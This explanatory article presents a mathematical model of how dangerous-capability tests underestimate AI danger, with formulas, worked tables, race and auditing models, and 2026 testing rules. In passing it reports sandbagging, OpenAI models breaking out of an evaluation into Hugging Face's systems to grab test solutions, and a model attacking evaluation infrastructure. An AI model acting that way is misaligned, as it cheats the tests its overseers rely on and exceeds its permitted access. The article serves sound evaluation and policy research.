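# The Bova, Di Stefano and Han model of when tests detect dangerous AI capabilities

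## What problem does the model address?

The Bova, Di Stefano and Han model is a mathematical model of how well tests can reveal dangerous abilities in AI systems. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han of Teesside University in England published it as a preprint in December 2024. Their main result is that tests that can confirm an ability but cannot rule one out will, on average, underestimate how dangerous a system is. The size of the underestimate depends on how well the tests cover the levels of danger just below the system's true level. If there are no good tests above a certain level, the underestimate grows quickly as systems pass that level, and evaluators may notice late, or never, that a system has become too dangerous to release.

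### What evaluators test, and what hangs on the result

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, and outsiders sometimes run more. In 2024, for example, two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, tested OpenAI's o1 model, as did the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

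Nobody can test for the harm directly, since that would mean causing it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators instead list the ways a system might cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that require the same abilities. They then try to get the system to do those tasks, and success triggers an action, such as withholding the model or halting its training until the developer has dealt with the risk. Evaluators who want earlier warning look for precursors, which are lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This helps only if there is enough time between the two for someone to act.

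A developer sets out such actions in advance in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also matches capability thresholds to precautions, but Anthropic admits there that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI,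 they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In the Bova, Di Stefano and Han model, the danger threshold is the level of danger that should trigger this kind of decision when an AI system crosses it.

OpenAI's tests of Astra, a model it released in September 2026, are an example of this. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, was the first public notice that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security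 rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra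 was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which its *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

### Why tests give a lower bound

When Astra broke out of a hardened browser, it proved that it could. Had it failed, the result would have been much harder to interpret. This asymmetry is central to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which argues that success at a task conclusively establishes the ability to do it, whereas failure is weak evidence of inability. A system that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have missed the instructions, tools or extra training that would have brought it out, and they have no principled way to know when they have tried hard enough. The system might even recognise the test and underperform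 on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills, it at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime, a Google effort, then improved the scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps, without changing the model itself. GPT-4 Turbo then exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The 5% score measured only what evaluators had so far got the model to do, which was far less than it could do.

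OpenAI accepts in its framework that a model may be able to do more than a test shows, describing any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Yet the same framework lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model lacks High or Critical capability if its scores on automated tests stay below preset thresholds. Companies have to decide on some basis, and in practice they treat a model's repeated failures on tests as evidence that it lacks the capability.

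Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse, provided that they are better than any likely attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators might, for example, have a version of the AI model without safety training, or permission to train it further. If they still failed to draw out a dangerous ability, attackers would probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. The argument also offers little reassurance about a system that acts on its own, because the system may be better at using its abilities than people are at finding them.

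The other half of the asymmetry is also less secure than "conclusively" suggests. A model that remembers an answer from its training data passes the test without having the ability, which is why OpenAI did not rely on Astra's perfect score. Models can also cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained test solutions, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. (In doing so they demonstrated a rather more alarming ability than a high score would have.)

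Bova, Di Stefano and Han assume that tests never raise a false alarm, though they may miss an ability that is there. The danger estimate, the highest danger level that the tests have detected, can therefore never exceed the true level. They made this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and they acknowledge that false alarms are plausible in real test suites.

### How dangerous, whether too dangerous, and how late

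The model puts all danger on a single scale, and each system's true danger level is hidden. A government that wants to follow the trend in AI danger needs estimates that stay close to the true level. The average gap between the two is the bias. A company deciding on a release may care only whether the system has passed the threshold, so its main concern is the miss probability, the chance that tests never detect a crossing. Tests may also detect a crossing some time after it happens. The detection lag is the average delay over the crossings that tests detect.

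Tests can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if all the tests are set just above the threshold, they may detect a crossing promptly but give no warning as systems approach it.

In real cases the detection lag is hard to observe. The 25 days between OpenAI's first notice about Astra and its conclusion that the model had reached Critical don't measure the lag, which began when Astra first acquired the ability, presumably during training and before anyone tested for it. The lag can also depend on how often a developer tests. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work that draws out less of what a model can do (Anthropic 2026). It accepted a possibly longer lag in exchange for more sensitive tests.

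By February 2026 Anthropic was also finding it difficult to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Underestimating a model's capabilities can also do damage before anyone invokes a threshold. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

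### Capability, harm and inclination

The danger level in the model represents what a system can do. How much harm results also depends on who has access to the system and what else they need. Producing a virus, for example, takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a protocol. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multistage work.

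The danger level also doesn't measure whether a system is inclined to misbehave. An obedient model can be dangerous because it helps a malicious user, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra is the more capable hacker, so it would rank as more dangerous on a scale of cyber capability even though it behaved better.

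Inclination enters the model indirectly. A system that deliberately fails its tests is harder to assess, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han list this among the reasons why tests may become less sensitive at high levels of danger.

### What the authors wanted to add

When the preprint appeared, the main frameworks for turning test results into decisions were qualitative. One was the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases often rest on the assumptions that a model which has not shown an ability in tests probably cannot do harm with it, and that precursors will show up before the dangerous ability does. Another was the responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its safety framework. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next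 capability level. The value of that commitment depends on Anthropic detecting the level in time.

Neither kind of document includes a general way to calculate the chance that tests will miss the dangerous capabilities they are meant to detect. Bova, Di Stefano and Han wanted to provide a formula for this that was simple enough for other researchers to insert into their own models of AI development. A model of rival companies choosing how much to spend on safety could then allow for tests detecting danger late, with the delay depending on how much the companies spend on testing.

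Bova, Di Stefano and Han came to the subject from the study of competition. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Paolo Bova*, Bova had studied whether rival AI firms would join a credible agreement to share windfall profits and, with Robert Trager and others, how advances in safety technology affect the choices of competing developers. Han had led a 2020 analysis of an idealised AI race.

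Bova, Di Stefano and Han chose the preprint's numbers only for illustration and did not apply the formula to a real system. They looked at how Apollo Research and METR had reported their tests of o1 and other models, largely as success rates or rates of scheming behaviour for groups of tasks. They concluded that such figures do not translate directly into the rate at which tests detect danger of a given severity, and they left a full case study to later work.

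## How does the model turn tests into a chance of detection?

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) base their model on three assumptions about tests, which they call propositions. From these they derive a formula for how likely tests are to detect a given level of danger. The bias, the miss probability and the detection lag all follow from that formula.

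### Three assumptions and a formula

First, evaluators can rank their tests on a single scale, y, by the severity of the danger each can detect. A test of whether a system can exploit a known software flaw might sit low on the scale, and a test of whether it can break into a well-defended network might sit higher. Second, the tests have a sensitivity, r(y), at each level. This is the rate, per unit of danger, at which they detect that a system has reached level y, ignoring the results of any harder tests. Third, the evaluators' danger estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test has detected danger.

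The model has no false alarms, so any test aimed above the system's true level, y_t, detects nothing, and the estimate lies between zero and y_t. The next step is to calculate how likely the estimate is to fall at each point in that range.

Test sensitivity is a rate, not a probability, so it can be greater than 1. If it is 2 across one unit of the scale, the chance that the tests in that unit detect anything is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. A sensitivity of 0.5 gives 39%, and 0.1 gives about 10%.

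Let F(y) be the probability that the estimate is no higher than y, which means that no test above y has detected anything. Let f(y) be the corresponding probability density. For the estimate to land at y, the tests at y must detect danger and all the tests above y must fail to, so

f(y) = r(y) F(y).

The density f is the derivative of F. Dividing both sides by F(y) therefore gives F′(y)/F(y) = r(y), and the left side is the derivative of ln F(y). The next step is to integrate from y up to y_t. At the top of that range F(y_t) = 1, because the estimate cannot exceed the true level, so ln F(y_t) = 0. The result is

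F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

This is the chance that no test between y and y_t detects anything. We can also derive it by cutting the range into thin slices of width Δ. The tests in a slice at level u detect nothing with a probability of about 1 − r(u)Δ. As Δ shrinks to zero, the product of these probabilities approaches the same exponential.

The multiplication is only valid if failures at one level carry no information about the chance of detection at another, an assumption Bova and colleagues state in their appendix. Statisticians call r(y) a reversed hazard rate. Block, Savits and Singh (1998), in *The Reversed Hazard Rate Function*, found such rates well suited to studying parallel systems, which keep working as long as one component works. A test suite is similar, since one successful test is enough to detect a danger. The reversed hazard rate of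 the highest of several independent variables is the sum of their individual rates, a standard result that *On the construction of bivariate linear exponential distribution with FGM family* (2015) restates. Four suites with a sensitivity of 0.5 each are therefore as good together as one with a sensitivity of 2, provided they are independent and don't have the same blind spots.

If every test fails, the estimate is zero, so the distribution has a lump of probability at zero, equal to F(0). With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, the chance of a zero estimate is 61% for a system at level 1 and 8% for a system at level 5.

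### Bias, misses and lag

The average estimate falls short of the true level by the area under F(y) between zero and y_t. If the sensitivity has the same value, k, at every level, this shortfall is

(1 − exp(−k·y_t))/k.

The average underestimate starts small, because the estimate cannot fall below zero and the true level is still close to zero. As systems become more dangerous, the underestimate approaches 1/k, where k is the test suite's sensitivity. A suite with a constant sensitivity of 0.5 eventually underestimates danger by about 2 units on average, and one with a sensitivity of 2 by about half a unit.

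If the sensitivity varies, the shortfall B grows at a rate of 1 − r(y_t)·B per unit of true danger. With no tests, each extra unit of danger adds a full unit to B.

The preprint is inconsistent about the sign of the bias. It defines bias as E[ŷ] − y_t, the average estimate minus the true level, which can only be zero or negative under the model's assumptions, but then describes it as positive. A footnote adds that false alarms could make the bias negative, so Bova and colleagues evidently meant the shortfall, y_t − E[ŷ].

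To calculate misses and lags, one also has to decide what happens when evaluators test a series of increasingly dangerous systems. Bova and colleagues assume that results persist. If the tests at level 5.5 fail to detect danger in the first system to reach that level, they go on failing for every later system. New information comes only from the tests between the old true level and the new one. The chance that a crossing is still undetected when systems have gone a distance x past the threshold is then

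S(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from the threshold to x above it.

If the scale ends at a distance L above the threshold, the miss probability is S(L). Only sensitivity above the threshold affects this probability. The choice of units doesn't change it, because halving the size of the units halves the sensitivity per unit and doubles the distance.

The overshoot is the distance x past the threshold at which tests detect the crossing. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the overshoot and the lag are the same number. Doubling that rate would halve the lag but leave the overshoot unchanged.

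With a constant sensitivity k and danger rising by one unit per step, the detection lag, which counts only detected crossings, is

1/k − L/(exp(kL) − 1).

The first term is what the average delay would be if the scale had no upper end. The second corrects for the slow detections that the end of the scale cuts off.

Persistence is a pessimistic assumption, and it can change the miss probability a good deal. In a footnote, Bova and colleagues describe an alternative in which each new system gets a fresh attempt at all the tests above the current estimate that it could pass. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a scale that runs five units past the threshold, tests miss 8% of crossings if results persist, but would miss about 0.06% if each unit of progress brought a fresh, independent round of tests. Bova and colleagues usually chose persistence because it makes the lag and the miss probability simpler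 to calculate and interpret.

### Evenly spread tests

In the preprint's main example, danger is on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and rises by 1 per time step. The example compares two test suites, one four times as sensitive as the other. Each suite's sensitivity is the same at every level of danger. The preprint gives only the ratio between the two rates, so the rates used here, 2 for the strong suite and 0.5 for the weak one, are inferred. They reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report.

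The table shows the results for these suites and for three other cases from the preprint, recalculated with the inferred rates.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Threshold | Strong suite: missed | Strong suite: lag | Weak suite: missed | Weak suite: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every level | 5 | under 0.01% | 0.50 | 8% | 1.55 |
| Drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 5 | 9% | 0.47 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, full rate above | 5 | 0.03% | 1.40 | 12% | 2.17 |
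| Drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 8 | 82% | 0.97 | 82% | 0.97 |

When the tests are spread evenly, the weak suite does better than one might expect. It misses only 8% of crossings, and its lag is 1.55 steps (the preprint gives 1.5), about three times that of the strong suite. Bova and colleagues attribute this to consistent testing. The weak suite has a modest chance of detecting the crossing in each of the five units of the scale above the threshold, and these chances add up.

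### Tests that run out above the threshold

Now suppose that evaluators could not afford to develop tests for the most severe dangers, perhaps because competition had cut their budget, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The bias then rises from 0.5 at level 6 to 3.6 at level 10 for the strong suite, and from 1.9 to 4.6 for the weak suite.

Misses also increase, because only the unit between 5 and 6 still has good tests above the threshold. The strong suite is sensitive enough to detect most crossings within that unit and misses 9%. The weak suite misses 41%.

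Yet the weak suite's average lag falls from 1.55 steps to 1.27, although its tests have become worse, because most of the slow detections have become misses, which the average leaves out. Out of 100 crossings, the weak suite detects 39 within the first step in both cases, since its tests between levels 5 and 6 are the same. With evenly spread tests, it detects just over half of the crossings later, after 2.4 steps on average, and misses the other 8. When the tests run out at level 6, it detects only 20 later, after 2.9 steps on average, and misses the other 41.

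Bova and colleagues point this out in a footnote and advise looking at both measures. They think the miss probability usually responds to changes in sensitivity much more than the lag does. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), a follow-up to the preprint, uses a median instead of an average but still counts only the cases in which detection happens.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate the delay between infection and symptoms during an outbreak. People with long delays have not fallen ill yet, so they are missing from the data. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) give the example of COVID-19 in early 2020, when the average incubation period appeared to be 3.49 days but was 4.69 after a correction for the missing cases. With the uncorrected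 figure, a 10-day quarantine would have seemed long enough to cover 99% of cases, when 14 days were needed.

One remedy is to give missed events the longest possible delay. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, a study of software for spotting disease outbreaks, measures delay as the share of an outbreak that has passed before detection, and scores a missed outbreak as 1. *Restricted mean survival time* explains a similar method in medical statistics, which averages patients' survival up to a fixed time, so patients still alive then count with the full period.

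In the Bova, Di Stefano and Han model, this would mean counting each missed crossing as a delay of five steps, the distance from the threshold to the end of the scale. As one would expect, the average delay now rises when the tests run out, from 1.84 steps to 2.79 for the weak suite and from 0.50 to 0.88 for the strong suite. Five steps is still an understatement, because a crossing still undetected at level 10 may go unnoticed for much longer.

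Moving the threshold changes the results as much as changing the tests does. When the threshold is well above the level where good testing stops, both suites miss more than 80% of crossings. At a threshold of 8, they both miss 82%, which reproduces the preprint's figures. The two suites perform identically here because they differ only below level 6, where a detection doesn't show whether a system has reached 8. A lower threshold leaves more good tests above it, so at level 3, for example, the weak suite would miss 15% of crossings instead of 41%.

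### Tests that start too late

Bova and colleagues also reverse the arrangement, setting sensitivity to 0.1 up to level 6 and to its full rate above that. This represents evaluators who have focused on the most severe dangers and know little about less severe ones. When systems reach the threshold at 5, the average estimate is only 1.1.

Once systems pass level 6, the strong suite makes up for this quickly. Its bias falls from 4.5 to 1.0 within one unit, and it eventually detects nearly every crossing. The weak suite's bias is still 3.5 at level 7. Both suites detect the crossing later than they would with evenly spread tests, because systems must first get through the poorly tested unit between levels 5 and 6. Bova and colleagues put the extra lag at about one step. With the inferred rates, it is 0.9 steps for the strong suite and 0.6 for the weak one.

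A gap in the middle has a similar effect on detection but is harder to anticipate. Suppose the strong suite covers every level except those between 4 and 6. (The preprint discusses this case without giving numbers, so these are only an illustration.) Evaluators track danger well up to level 4, with a bias of about 0.5. The estimate then stops rising while the true level keeps rising, so the bias reaches 1.5 at the threshold and 2.5 at level 6. The tests have no chance of detecting the crossing until level 6, and the lag is 1.5 steps. Just as systems were becoming too dangerous to release, a policymaker who saw only the estimates might conclude that danger had levelled off.

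### Two ways for testing to fail

Bova and colleagues draw two failure modes from their examples. One is that the bias can change much faster once AI systems become more capable. A suite's estimates can stay close to the true level of danger for a long time and then become inaccurate within a few units, as happens with both suites after level 6. This can happen even if a suite has been accurate so far, because the bias depends on how sensitive the tests are just below the current level of danger.

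The other failure mode occurs when evaluators concentrate their tests below the threshold and neglect the levels above it. Bova and colleagues describe the result as a large lag in noticing that systems have crossed the threshold, but it would be more accurate to describe it as missing the crossing altogether. With the threshold at 8 and few tests above it, the tests miss 82% of crossings, while the lag is only about one step, shorter than the weak suite's lag with evenly spread tests.

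Evaluators can fix one failure without fixing the other. In the reversed case, they could extend the strong tests down to level 5, the threshold. The lag would return to 0.5 steps and the suite would miss almost nothing. But the average estimate would still be 1.1 when systems reached the threshold, so governments and companies would have had almost no warning that they were close to it.

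## How does competition make detection later, and what could policy do?

The examples so far assumed gaps in testing without explaining them. Bova and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to uncertainty about how AI capabilities will develop and to competition between developers. They base their account of competition on earlier models of technology races, in which a developer that takes fewer precautions moves faster.

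### Why racing developers cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals.

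Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With e and μ both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Five teams cause one 80% of the time. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they take full precautions.

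More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own capabilities. This complicates the case for capability testing, since published results could show developers how close their rivals are. But the race model leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is that a bad result can stop a release.

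*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. An unsafe developer moves *a* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*. If all developers are unsafe, the race ends in 1/*a* of the time, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. When the race is short, developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*a*. However, an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize, so developers who imitate their most successful rivals become safe only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*a*).

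If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers race unsafely although all of them would gain from caution. They conclude that regulation helps in this zone but does harm below it, where speed is worth the risk. They measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, so counting harm to the public would justify regulation at lower risks too.

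### How to pay auditors

Bova, Di Stefano and Han had already extended this race to include private auditors in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), which examines how a government should pay auditors if it can't tell good ones from bad. In their main example, a good auditor catches unsafe behaviour with a probability of 0.6 and a bad one never does, but good auditing costs 1 more than the auditor can earn from it. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how careful to be.

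Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and has a payoff of −1, while a bad auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any who fail to detect unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor whose presence keeps companies careful earns 0.2, while a bad auditor loses the payment and earns nothing. In the simulations, this attracts many good auditors and reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but also slows some companies down when the risks are low. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), keeps this recommendation and renames bounties "Adversarial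 Incentives".

The government can take the money back only if it finds out what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to be able to monitor the market well itself. This could be hard because, in the detection model, tests can miss a dangerous capability indefinitely, and a bad auditor would then keep the payment.

### When investment in tests falls

In the detection preprint, Bova and colleagues assume that investment in new tests falls as competition intensifies, and simulate the consequences. They do not model a game in which developers choose how much to spend on tests or respond to rivals. Their reasons for the assumption are plausible. Users attract more users, so the first company to release a product gains a lasting advantage, and a company that can guess its rivals' release dates has a deadline for its own testing.

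In the simulation, developers spend heavily on tests at first and build some for dangers that systems can't yet pose. The bias shrinks as systems reach these well-tested levels. By the formula for the shortfall, this can happen only while the sensitivity at the current level is greater than 1 divided by the bias. Investment in new tests then falls quickly, especially in tests for the most severe dangers. Once systems move beyond the levels that the early tests cover, sensitivity drops sharply, a large bias appears just past the danger threshold, and evaluators are very unlikely to detect that a system has crossed it. Until then the estimates had been improving, so governments might well have thought that they understood the danger.

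The simulation therefore shows what would happen if investment in tests fell, but provides no evidence that competition makes it fall. Developers might instead spend more on tests as the stakes rose, if they expected to lose customers or their licence when an undetected danger came to light. Deriving how much they would spend would require a game-theoretic model in which developers weigh those losses against the advantage of an early release.

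Testing after release could make up for some of the neglect, since outsiders can then use the model without a deadline. Bova and colleagues doubt that this would correct estimates quickly. Companies may prefer to test for risks that fall as models improve, because the results make their products look safe. Independent teams also have to start preparing for the next model.

Their list of barriers to testing includes several others, besides the risk that systems underperform on purpose:

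- Rapid growth in funding and computing power leaves less time to build tests, and larger jumps between systems make sudden changes in bias more common.
- Danger may rise slowly as general capabilities improve and then accelerate, so that past trends give no warning.
- Developers may report risks only after applying safeguards, and continue training however dangerous the model would be without them.

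Developers may also dismiss a warning as a false alarm, especially when a deadline is close, and run new tests mainly to justify the dismissal. The detection lag doesn't capture this, because it ends when a test detects the crossing, even if nobody acts for months. The model also has no false alarms, so dismissing a warning would always be a mistake in it. In practice some dismissals are justified, which makes the mistaken ones harder to recognise.

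### Speed and neglect

Competition could both speed up AI progress and reduce spending on tests. The preprint does not separate these effects, but its formula can be used to do so. Suppose danger rises by v units a year, and evaluators spend each year's budget on tests for the levels that systems will reach that year. Let b be the total sensitivity that the budget buys. Spreading it over v units of danger gives a sensitivity of b/v. If the scale has no upper end, the average overshoot is then v/b. Dividing by v gives an average lag of 1/b years, which does not depend on v.

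The lag between systems crossing the threshold and evaluators detecting it depends only on the budget. If progress doubles in speed and the budget stays the same, the lag doesn't change, but systems are twice as far past the threshold when evaluators detect the crossing. Halving the budget doubles both the lag and how far systems get past the threshold before detection.

With v = 1 and b = 2, for example, the overshoot averages half a unit and the lag averages six months. If competition doubles v and halves b, the overshoot quadruples to 2 units and the lag doubles to a year, so the strong test suite from the earlier examples performs like the weak one.

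A budget that keeps falling is worse, because evaluators with any constant budget would eventually detect every crossing. If b were 1 at the time of the crossing and then halved every year, they would never detect 24% of crossings. All these figures assume that tests for severe dangers cost no more than other tests, as Bova and colleagues do in their simulations.

### Where to spend a limited budget

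Evaluators with limited money have to choose between testing for dangers close to the current estimate and testing for dangers near the threshold. Bova and colleagues find that concentrating on either can backfire.

If evaluators test only close to the current estimate, the bias accumulates. Suppose danger rises by one unit per step, and at each step evaluators build tests for the unit just above their estimate. Even if these tests always work, the estimate rises by only one unit per step, so any existing gap between the estimate and the actual danger never closes. If some tests fail, or if danger accelerates, the gap widens. Evaluators who then forecast from their past estimates will also aim the next tests too low.

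Testing only at the threshold may give governments too little warning to prepare a response. If they have set the threshold too high, harm could occur before any test detects danger. Funders who see little sign of danger may even cut the budget for tests.

Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting a fixed budget between the two, but they don't work out an optimal split. The table uses the detection formula to compare four ways of spending the same budget. Danger again runs from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. The budget is enough for a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level or 1 at half the levels.

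| Levels tested | Sensitivity there | Average underestimate at the threshold | Crossings missed | Detection lag (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 8% | 1.55 |
| 0 to 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | none detected |
| 5 to 10 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| 3 to 8 | 1 | 1.3 | 5% | 0.84 |

The results support testing on both sides of the threshold, but not spreading tests evenly. Testing from level 3 to level 8 does better than even coverage on all three measures. With this range, though, evaluators see nothing until systems reach level 3, and they rely on the threshold being in the right place. If they later decided that the threshold should have been level 8, they would miss every crossing, whereas even coverage would miss 37%. Evaluators should therefore concentrate tests around the threshold if they are confident about it, and otherwise spread them out.

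Bova and colleagues argue that evaluators who start late need to invest more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger. Under their assumption about costs, the shorter time alone raises the spending needed per year but not the total. The total rises because late starters know less about how quickly danger is growing, so they waste more money on tests at the wrong levels.

Evaluators can also use the tests below the threshold as an early alarm. If they set the alarm 2 units below the threshold, the chance that it has sounded by the time systems cross the threshold is 1 − exp(−2k), where k is the sensitivity of the tests in between. The chance is 63% for a sensitivity of 0.5 and 98% for a sensitivity of 2. If danger rises by one unit per step, the average warning is 0.7 steps with the weaker tests and 1.5 with the stronger ones, counting a late alarm as no warning. For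 a 95% chance of an alarm in time, evaluators need a margin of 1.5 units with the stronger tests and 6 units with the weaker ones, which is more than the distance from zero to the threshold. However, a low alarm will sometimes hold up systems that are still well short of the threshold.

### From test results to a policy response

Bova and colleagues apply the model to six hypothetical situations facing a government that wants to avoid even moderate risks of catastrophe. In one, tests show danger rising slowly and steadily, still well below any threshold, and no incidents have occurred. Bova and colleagues infer that the estimates may be accurate, but evaluators would see much the same thing if their tests were close to the limit of what they can detect, so the government should fund new kinds of test at or near the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down beforehand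 what results they would expect if the current estimates were right, and what results if the estimates were too low. The government can then reallocate funding based on the results. This seems to be their most practical proposal, because it could reveal a gap in the tests before systems reach it.

The situation is more urgent when evaluators have repeatedly underestimated new systems at release, estimates are approaching the threshold, and companies are about to release more capable systems. Bova and colleagues infer that the new systems may then pose unacceptable risks that tests would not detect. They suggest that the government consider requiring companies to scale up in small steps, to allow more time for testing and safety research. If the problem needs international agreement, they suggest considering a coordinated pause.

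The calculation of speed and budget suggests that slower progress would reduce how far systems get past the threshold before anyone notices, but evaluators would not notice any sooner unless they also had more money for tests. A pause would help more if evaluators used it to build the missing tests.

### Testing duties in late 2026

In 2024 Bova and colleagues described all AI safety evaluations as voluntary, which is no longer true. According to a legal summary by METR (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, including by evaluating the models. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026. They can comply by following a Code of Practice, which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined to sign, so it has to find another way to show that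 it complies.

The code recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. It also expects developers to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer, and at least every six months after that for their most capable models. Rules like these suit the problem in the race models, because a company loses less by testing properly if its rivals have to do the same, but the 20 days are only a recommendation.

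American state laws rely more on companies' own plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. The law makes a company's promises binding but doesn't require it to promise much testing. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027.

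Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. METR points out that these will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The law forbids tying an auditor's pay to the findings, which rules out bounties. A vigilant incentive would go further than a bounty by making auditors lose money when they missed something. Some states are also considering letting private organisations certify AI developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers, who might then have a financial reason to lower their standards.

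According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Its own arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, though the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

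### Do developers shorten testing under pressure?

The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Bova and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model to support their claim that leading developers typically give outside evaluators limited time. METR had far fewer resources for testing o1 than its example protocol recommends, and expected its results to understate what the model could do.

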